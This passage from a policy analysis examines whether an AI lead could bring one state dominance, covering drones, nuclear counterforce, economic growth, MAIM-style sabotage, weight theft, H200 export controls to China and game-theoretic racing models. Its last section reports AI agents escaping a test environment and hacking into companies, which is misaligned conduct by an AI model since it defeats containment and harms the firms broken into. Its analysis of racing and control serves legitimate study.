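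### Weapons that somebody has to build

New weapons take longer, because they have to be manufactured after they are designed. Suppose A's AI designs a drone that can get past any existing air defence, and B's AI produces an equally good design four months later. Each country needs a year to build its factories. If A's factories make 100,000 drones a month, A will have 400,000 before B has any. But if B's factories make 200,000 a month, B will have as many as A after another four months.

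A can therefore dominate only if 400,000 drones can defeat everything B already has and A attacks in time. AI might cut construction from a year to a month, but if it does this for both countries, A still has only four months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and that robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to produce them quickly, at least in the short term.

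Robot factories that build more robot factories could change the result. A four-month lead would give A 16 times B's output if output doubled every month, but only 1.26 times if it doubled every year.

Armed forces also have to learn how to use new weapons. A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examines how AI could affect four contests in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Its preliminary findings suggest that the American military may have to change important parts of how it operates to benefit from AI. Those changes would add to the conversion time after factories had built the weapons.

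### Disarming a nuclear power

As long as B can destroy A's cities in return, A can't safely use its other advantages to conquer B. A strategic monopoly therefore requires a way to destroy or block nearly all of B's nuclear weapons. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says this would take finding submarines and mobile launchers, guiding missiles more precisely, and intercepting whatever survives. He thinks it could become feasible if AI sped up military research and made large structures in space much cheaper. Aschenbrenner adds that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage B's nuclear forces from inside the country.

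A would need an extremely high success rate. Suppose B has 300 warheads and A wants a 90 per cent chance that none will reach it. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', each must have at most about a 1 in 2,850 chance of getting through. Destroying 98 per cent of them before launch and intercepting 98 per cent of the rest would not quite be enough. Aschenbrenner argues that missile defence can work, citing Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1 per cent that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

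A also can't assume its failures would be independent. If it misses one submarine, every warhead on board survives, and if B has a type of decoy that A doesn't know about, many warheads might get through. A could test each part of its system but not rehearse the whole attack against B's real forces.

A would need time to launch the satellites and build the interceptors, and B could use that time to add warheads, build better decoys or prepare to launch as soon as it detected an attack. The last of these would make accidental war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that even a mistaken belief that a rival can find nuclear weapons could weaken deterrence. During the Cold War, the United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to intercept Soviet missiles, but failed to develop a reliable shield. I therefore doubt that A would succeed quickly, although superintelligent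 engineers might solve problems that human engineers did not.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A might dominate without attacking anyone if its economy became much larger than all the others combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Tom Davidson, 2025) examines how this could happen. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, which raises output further. Growth might then speed up as the economy expands, which happens when φ is above 1.

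The pace would be far faster than any in history. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, a rate that doubles it about every 35 years. Davidson forecast that factories, machines and other physical capital might double in about a year once AI could do all human intellectual work, though he later thought faster doubling more plausible. He says most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

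A large economy can still fall behind if everyone else trades together. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If all other countries formed a single trading bloc, that bloc would be larger and grow faster. Davidson therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from the rest.

The size of its head start determines whether it gets there. Suppose a country with 25 per cent of world output begins doubling its economy every year, and the rest of the world does the same after a delay. Ignoring any growth elsewhere during the delay, the country's share would rise as follows:

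| Delay before the others begin | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| **4 months** | 30% |
| **1 year** | 40% |
| **2 years** | 57% |
| **3 years** | 73% |

The leader passes half of world output after about 19 months, so a four-month lead would be far too short for the United States alone. But Davidson points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they could try to outgrow everyone else without a head start.

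A country leading in AI would also have to stop its technology from spreading. American AI companies could make a lot of money by helping German firms build robots in existing German factories, and Davidson expects most manufacturing after an AI breakthrough to take place outside the United States. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many of these sales. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and aims for American dominance, partly through technology exports. Exports may make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also help those countries grow.

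Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from others. A reader commenting on a forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that automated research would make secrets easier to keep, and that even a small country with a long enough head start could then succeed, as long as the rest of the world neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo.

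But a country that expects to become powerless has good reason to do one or the other. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, so he doesn't test the premise that rivals can't respond.

His argument also has to account for the ceiling that eventually stops the leader's growth and lets others catch up. One possible answer is that the leader could take resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a leader that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could keep its advantage after its technology stopped improving. Nobody knows whether the first country to reach these resources could keep others away from them.

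### Inventing AI and putting it to use

In each of these cases, much depends on how far behind B is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If no single step brings dominance, A has to be many steps ahead to dominate B, and B can prevent this by staying fairly close, without having to win the race.

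A country with the best AI may still be slow to use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power mainly as they spread through whole economies. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook other industrial powers partly by training many mechanical engineers and spreading new machine tools across its industries.

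If A invents an AI system four months before B but takes ten years to spread it through its firms and armed forces, while B takes six, B will finish more than three and a half years earlier. Ding and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to military power in 2023. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ding and Dafoe thought it unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

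Ding's historical cases are good evidence about AI that works as a tool, since people have to learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but a superintelligent system might plan the new factory, write its software and control its robots itself. It would still have to wait for land, electricity and machines, and for officials to trust it with weapons.

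### Stopping the leader by sabotage

B might also slow A down. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate them, and that fear of sabotage will deter states from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. B could begin with spying and then secretly corrupt A's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply of A's data centre through the internet, and finally use missiles.

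Hendrycks and colleagues think A would struggle to protect itself. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. If B is only four months behind, it just has to delay A's project by four months rather than destroy it.

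In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several critics and distinguish MAIM from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but B would sabotage A's project before A could use it. B therefore doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and its sabotage can work even if A never learns who was responsible.

Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that A may risk sabotage because stopping its project would also mean losing it. If a project costs $200 billion, success would be worth $1 trillion and B's sabotage fails 30 per cent of the time, A can expect to gain $100 billion by going ahead. With that cost and payoff, B's threat deters A only if sabotage works more than 80 per cent of the time, or if B threatens further harm.

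Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop A. A would have to spend money on defence instead of research, and B could step up its attacks to show that it was serious. But each escalation brings the two countries closer to war, and A might see the sabotage as the start of one.

B must also know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether states can judge each other's progress by watching their chips and data centres. B may wait until A already has superintelligence, or act too early and attack a harmless project. David Abecassis, another critic, warned that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years. They also propose inspections, which could give B better information than spying if A agreed to them.

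Better algorithms would gradually make sabotage harder. If their efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today will need about 1,600 in 27 months. A could then train the model at a smaller site or spread the work across several sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM could delay superintelligence for a while but probably not prevent it. They also worry that if A's computer security became very good, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles.

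Some analysts think states should prepare to live with a rival's lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI weapons. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Other RAND work suggests that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with AI accidents and disruption.

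There is much more evidence that states can sabotage one another's projects than evidence that the threat of sabotage would keep them from racing. Stuxnet shows that a secret attack can damage a well-guarded facility. But Iran continued its nuclear programme despite years of sabotage and the assassination of several of its scientists, which suggests that a determined government may accept such losses.

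### What a thief or a conqueror could take

B could also try to take A's AI for itself. Van Evera's transfer discount, the value lost when a resource changes hands, would depend on which part of A's AI industry B got:

| What B takes | What B needs to use it | Likely transfer discount | Does A lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | Its own chips and skilled staff | Small | No |
| **A data centre** | Electricity, spare parts and working software | Large | Yes |
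| **Research staff** | Their willing cooperation | Large | Yes |

A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, fit in computer files. A perfect copy can do everything the original can, and B could use it without policing anyone. The researchers who trained the model are much harder to exploit, for the reasons Brooks gave about conquered knowledge economies. A could wreck a data centre before B captured it, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe how chips could lock themselves after crossing a border without permission.

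Weights are less useful to a thief with few chips to run them, and they go out of date. If A's software keeps doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months and B can't improve what it stole, B will have half of A's efficiency after 4.5 months and a quarter after nine.

A also keeps its own copy of the weights, so stealing them can help B catch up but can't, by itself, put B ahead. Aschenbrenner fears that China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and then overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions, but in that case China's lead would come from its greater speed after the theft.

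Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models' weights. They describe a five-level security scale on which only level five protects against the most important operations of the most capable states. Companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would probably take more than a few months.

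Van Evera considered resources most dangerous when they are both cumulative and exposed. Weights that can do AI research are both, but B can steal them without an invasion. Weak security may therefore make A less likely to dominate and give B less reason to attack. If A protects its weights so well that B can't copy them, B may decide that destroying the data centre is the only way to keep up.

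## Selling AI chips to a rival

A thief who copies an AI model still needs chips to run it, and a laboratory needs many more to train a better one. American companies design the most powerful of these chips, and since 2022 the United States has repeatedly changed its rules on which of them China may buy.

AI chips are a harder case than wine or a steelworks because a buyer can use them in very different ways. The same chip can recommend videos, search a rival's computer systems for flaws or run experiments that lead to a better model. The gains from faster AI research may compound, so a sale could harm the seller's position more in five years than on the day of delivery.

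### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, responded with versions for China that exchanged data with one another more slowly. Washington restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which has much less computing power. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed its decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

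The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power by the measure the American rules use. President Trump decided to allow its sale to China in December 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia could supply approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge applications case by case. One condition, listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), was that exporters could send China no more than half as many chips as they shipped to American customers.

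Few chips arrived at first. By May about ten companies had clearance, but none had received a delivery (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By then Beijing was also an obstacle. In August it approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

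The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made the licensing figures public in November. They cover the H200 and an equivalent chip from AMD, another American company. Together with press reports of deliveries, they show how much the numbers shrank between application and use:

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| **Sought for Chinese buyers, December 2025 to May 2026** | 3.4 million |
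| **Approved by the Commerce Department** | 879,000 |
| **H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission** | About 600,000 |
| **H200s received by each of several large internet companies** | About 10,000 |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of the H200 and related chips for the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either the press count is too high or Nvidia recorded most of these sales elsewhere, for example under server makers in other countries.

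In mid-November the government restricted another route, Chinese companies' remote use of chips in third countries, with controls announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give such a company more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

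A day later Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The announcement came during an eleven-day period when Jensen Huang was not chief executive. On his return, Huang told Congress that he still favoured sales within limits. At the start of December 2026 American rules still allowed licensed H200 sales, but Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and Beijing was restricting imports. Congress was considering tighter limits. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes one bill that would let Congress block chip licences much as it can block arms sales.

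### The case for refusing

Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Under the older aim, a government can sell its rival last year's chips and still be ahead, but if it wants the largest possible lead, it has some reason to object to any sale that helps its rival catch up.

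The H200 decision was closer to the older approach. The chip is two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November that he might allow sales of Blackwell, the generation in between, in two or three years, when it will no longer be the most advanced.

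Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known argument for a large lead in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

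Amodei presented the lasting lead as a possibility, and it depends on the same premises as the earlier argument that a small lead in AI research could decide the contest. But if those premises hold, the controls have to keep China short of chips only while the leader pulls away.

### The case for selling

Huang argues that sales would make America stronger, partly because they pay for research. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in about $17 billion in revenue from China, 13 per cent of its total, and spent about $13 billion on research and development. If it spends a tenth of its revenue on research, the quarter's $2.4 billion would fund about $240 million of that spending.

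Sales might also keep China dependent. Engineers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips need time and money to move it to another company's chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs a financial services company, comparing the strategy to a drug dealer's. Once China is hooked, he said, "we have power over them". Using such power can be dangerous, as the 1941 oil embargo on Japan showed. Cutting off chips would also do less immediate harm than cutting off oil, because China would still have the chips it had bought.

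Finally, Huang warns that a ban helps Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, Huawei gets their orders and can learn from filling them, as Japan's protected firms did after the Second World War.

Huang and Amodei both have money at stake. Nvidia profits from sales to China, while Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that would use the chips. Their arguments therefore need checking against evidence on what the chips would do and how soon, who would gain more, and what happens when Washington blocks the sales.

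### How much would serve the army or AI research?

According to the committee's figures, Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the car maker BYD for 4,000. Together that is 31 per cent of the total, and the Pentagon lists all four as companies with alleged links to China's military. But the list doesn't specify how each company would use the chips. Tencent runs China's most popular messaging service and sells video games, so it could use 150,000 chips without doing any work for the military.

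Other buyers are more worrying. A university with deep ties to the Chinese army bought H200s in October despite being on an American export blacklist, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The New York Times visited the registered address of New Matrix, an approved buyer, and found an empty building. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* (2026) adds that two analysts suspected the company of being a front. If Commerce can't establish who a buyer is, it is unlikely to learn what the buyer does with the chips.

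These cases show that military use is possible but not how common it is. Even a small share could matter. One per cent of Tencent's approved chips would be 1,500, twice the threshold at which the remote-access rule requires a licence.

Research probably takes a much larger share than the army does. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. A Chinese internet company with hundreds of millions of customers might devote less of its computing to research, but even a modest amount can support significant work. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips to train V3, the base model for R1. One company's delivery of 10,000 H200s is almost five times as many chips.

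Washington can't solve the problem by approving only harmless uses. The remote-access rule exempts the systems that recommend products and videos, for example. But a company that rents American chips for recommendations can move its own chips from that work to research, just as B could move workers from its vineyards into shipyards once it imported wine.

### How soon would the chips matter?

More than eight months passed between Trump's announcement and Beijing's August approvals, which is longer than the engineering takes. A company can run existing models as soon as the chips are in a data centre with enough power. Training a new model takes longer, but DeepSeek needed less than two months for the main training run of V3. Even if installation took three months and training another three, the buyer could have a better model within half a year of the sale.

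That conversion time is short enough to affect the contest in AI, which nobody expects to end within six months. Military use would take longer, since armed forces also have to learn to use a new model.

Renting chips is even faster, because the data centre already exists. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, referred to reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But the United States may be able to cut off access to rented chips later, which it can't do after a sale.

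### Whose growth does a sale raise more?

The answer depends partly on whether Nvidia has other customers for the same chips. Suppose A's company can make a chip for $10,000 and sell it to B for $25,000. B gains $10,000, the amount by which the chip is worth more to it than its price. If the chip helps B's research and the benefits compound, B's gain might be $50,000 instead. With these invented figures, A should refuse the sale if its security weight, w, is above the following levels:

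| | Nobody else wants the chip | Another customer would pay $24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **B gains $10,000** | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| **B gains $50,000** | 0.3 | 0.02 |

If nobody else wants the chip, A loses its whole $15,000 profit by refusing to sell to B. If another customer will pay almost as much, refusing costs A only $1,000, so even a slight fear of B justifies refusing.

Nvidia's account of its market is closer to the right-hand column. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive in November, said demand exceeded supply by so much that the remote-access rule would have no effect on total revenue. But the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Kress is right, the argument that foreign sales pay for American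 research is weak, because sales to other customers would pay for it anyway. Nvidia may have fewer alternative buyers for H200s than for its newest chips. But AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, so making more H200s for China could still leave fewer chips for American laboratories.

A sale also has a much larger proportional effect on China. In December 2025 Chris McGuire, a former American official, estimated that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. If he is right, selling 4 per cent of Nvidia's output to China would give Chinese buyers as much new computing power as Huawei's entire production for the year, and would leave everyone else with 96 per cent of what they could have bought. McGuire is a critic of the sales, and estimates of Huawei's production are uncertain. But unless his figure is far too low, the sale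 would help Chinese AI research more than American research.

### Does refusal deny the chips or only delay them?

Controls have made chips harder to get. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. The licence applications, which covered 3.4 million chips, also suggest that Chinese companies couldn't get all they wanted at home, though applicants may have asked for more than they expected to receive.

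Some chips reach China anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Huang conceded under oath in December 2026 that buyers had diverted some Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia now plans to require some overseas data centres to use a tool that checks where their chips are. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

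Beijing's import limits support one of Huang's claims and undermine another. If Chinese officials are keeping Nvidia's chips out to help Huawei, they evidently agree with him that American competition would hold Huawei back. But the limits also show that Washington can't make China dependent just by permitting sales, and that Beijing can protect Huawei's market whatever Washington does. Amodei similarly wrote in January 2026 that China will build its own chip industry "one way or another", and that selling it chips only helps it in the meantime.

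China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls. This supports Amodei's view that the government would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. The controls probably had more effect on private buyers. Companies such as Tencent had little reason to use Huawei's chips while they could freely buy better ones from Nvidia.

More orders help Huawei only if it can fill them, which requires factories with advanced machines. Most of these machines come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Banning chip sales to China while strictly limiting its access to the machines could keep it short of computing power for years. If China can get the machines, a chip ban may do more to speed up its own production. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial, and warned that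 the American lead was "not irreversible".

Refusing to sell may therefore leave China with less computing power now but a stronger chip industry later. Suppose a ban halves China's supply of AI chips until 2030 but leads Huawei to catch up with Nvidia in 2032 instead of 2035. A government that expects AI research to accelerate sharply in the next few years would accept that trade-off, while one that expects AI to change the balance of power slowly, as electricity did, would worry more about the 2030s and might prefer to sell.

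## What belief in a decisive lead does to cooperation

A government has to decide whether to sell chips or limit its AI research before it knows what a lead in AI is worth. If it believes that a small lead will soon bring dominance, it will find an agreement with a rival harder to keep, even if the belief is false.

Suppose states A and B agree not to let AI systems carry out AI research without people checking each step. A state that breaks the agreement is racing. Each state's payoffs are those of Gowa and Mansfield's tariff game: 3 if it races while the other keeps the agreement, 2 if both keep it, 1 if both race, and 0 if it keeps the agreement while the other races.

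A's belief raises its security weight, w, because each gain B makes might now help B dominate A. A higher w raises the discount factor, δ, that cooperation needs. The belief also lowers the δ that A actually has, because one side may soon win and end the game. Ignoring impatience, a 5 per cent chance that each round will be the last gives a δ of 0.95, and a 20 per cent chance gives 0.80:

| | w = 0.4 (needs a δ of 0.75) | w = 0.7 (needs a δ of 0.89) |
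|---|---|---|
| **5% chance of ending (δ = 0.95)** | Agreement holds | Agreement holds |
| **20% chance of ending (δ = 0.80)** | Agreement holds | Agreement fails |

In this illustrative arithmetic, the agreement survives a higher w or a lower δ, but not both together.

Faster detection could sustain cooperation. A round lasts as long as a state can race before its rival notices and responds. If the game has a 20 per cent chance of ending each year and B takes a year to notice, δ is 0.80. If inspectors would catch A within three months, δ is about 0.95 a round, which is high enough for cooperation even when w is 0.7.

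The formula also assumes that racing doesn't affect who wins in the end. Suppose winning is worth 10 more than losing, and racing alone for one round raises A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A's payoff from cheating rises by 1 and B's falls by 1. With w at 0.4, the minimum δ for cooperation rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so an agreement that would have survived at a δ of 0.80 fails.

### A race that harms both

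Fear of a disaster works in the other direction. Suppose an uncontrolled race would probably end with AI that neither state can control. Racing together now costs each state 2, and a state that holds back alone loses 3:

| | B keeps the agreement | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

With w at 0.7, cooperation now needs a δ of 0.79 instead of 0.89, so it is just possible again at 0.80. The agreement fails if w rises above about 0.71, though these numbers are also only illustrative.

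Part of the difficulty comes from A treating B's losses as its own gains. If A counts 70 per cent of B's gains as its own loss but gives no weight to B's losses, the requirement falls to 0.48. The Americans surveyed during the trade war felt somewhat like this about China.

Both governments have to believe in the danger, though. If B thinks the race is safe, it still sees the original payoffs and needs a δ of 0.89 to stay in the agreement, even if A fears disaster.

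### Whether to start recursive self-improvement

At a workshop in October 2026, some participants described recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma and others disagreed. Conitzer tried to settle the question with a game in which two parties each decide whether to start the process. A party that starts gains 1 but causes expected damage of r to both parties, so if both start, each suffers expected damage of 2r.

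A party that starts changes its own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. The result depends on the size of r:

| Expected damage, r | What each party does | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| **1/4** | Starts | +1/2 |
| **3/4** | Starts | −1/2 |
| **3/2** | Abstains | 0 |

Only the middle row is a prisoner's dilemma: both parties start, although both would be better off if neither did. This happens whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. When r is above 1, a party expects to hurt itself by starting, so it has no reason to start even if its rival does.

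Conitzer then drops the assumption that the risks add up. The process might be either always disastrous or always safe, with nobody knowing which, in which case a second project adds no further danger. If r is 3/2 and B has already started, A gets −1/2 by joining in and −3/2 by abstaining, so it starts too. If B abstains, A does better to abstain as well. It is therefore stable for both to start or for both to abstain, but both parties prefer that nobody starts.

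Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour lights candles, the other may as well enjoy some too, because if the house is that flammable, the first neighbour's candles will burn it down anyway. He suggests that they might get into this position by habit, if they had always lit small candles and then only large ones were on sale. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

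In a game like this, each party mainly needs to be confident the other will abstain. That should be easier to arrange than cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where a party wants to start even if it is sure the other won't. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two assumptions about risk. If a second project adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and one where the parties mainly need confidence in each other when r is between 1 and 2.

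Belief in a decisive lead can make the choice harder. In the earlier case where risks add up and r is 3/2, both parties abstain. Now suppose each expects to lose another 1 if it abstains while its rival starts, because the rival would then dominate it. If B starts, A gets −2 by starting and −2.5 by abstaining, so it starts. The parties again need confidence in each other. If each also expects dominance to be worth more than 1/2 to a party that starts alone, both will start whatever the other does and end up with −2, even though each expects the process to do it more harm than good.

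### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studied an earlier version of this problem, in which teams choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

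A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. Enmity is much like w. A team that expects the winner to dominate it has an e close to 1, so a rival's success is almost as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, n being the number of teams. These effects balance when

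s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is greater than 1. With two teams and μ at 1, the formulas for different levels of information give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| **0.7** | 29% | 61% | 54% |
| **1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |

More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.7 and no information, it rises from 29 per cent with two teams to 71 per cent with five. The chance falls if skill matters more than risk-taking, because a team then gains less by skipping precautions.

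Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities increases the danger. When everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. It can be careful if it is far ahead, but has to take risks if its rival is close.

This is an argument for export controls, because a leader that slows its rival may have more time for safety. But controls may also increase enmity. Suppose A leads by 0.35 and e is 0.7, so A chooses a safety level of 0.5. If controls increase A's lead to 0.5 but also raise e to 1, A's safety level is still 0.5.

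Information about a rival can help or harm an agreement, depending on what it reveals. In the repeated game, an agreement works only if each side can detect cheating, so an inspector who confirms that B is testing its models helps to keep the agreement. But if the inspector also reveals that B is only a week behind, A has a reason to skip its own tests. Inspectors may find it hard to report whether B is testing without revealing how far behind it is.

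### Do governments exaggerate what a lead is worth?

Van Evera's untested view that governments usually exaggerate how cumulative gains are may hold for AI too. The argument for a decisive lead holds only if all five of its premises are true, and so far the feedback in AI research looks weak and leads have been short.

Some of the people who warn governments about losing the race also benefit from the warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that companies such as OpenAI have opposed rules on using copyrighted material by saying that such rules would hurt the United States in its race with China. A government that hears this often may come to overestimate how much each rule would set it back in the race.

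But most of Van Evera's reasons for expecting conquest to bring less power concern people and territory, so they don't apply to a copied AI model. He also accepted that governments have sometimes been right to worry. And unlike a steelworks, an AI system may help design its successor. Van Evera's work is therefore a good reason to doubt claims about today's leads of a few months, but it is little guide to what a fully automated laboratory could do.

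Either mistake could do great harm. B may come to dominate A if A wrongly dismisses the danger. If A wrongly believes in it, A may start a race that neither state needed, and B may take A's haste as evidence that a decisive lead is possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state should not treat its rival's decision to race as fixed, because its own racing makes the rival more likely to race. They also warn that belief in a decisive lead gives states a reason for preventive war.

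### What the laboratories said and did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

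A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the following day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

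The statement fits a prisoner's dilemma, since people at rival companies were asking for help to do together what none wanted to do alone. But they asked for ways to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, as thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing therefore did not set their companies back in the race. In early September, lawmakers responsible for three state AI safety laws went further, calling on all the leading laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

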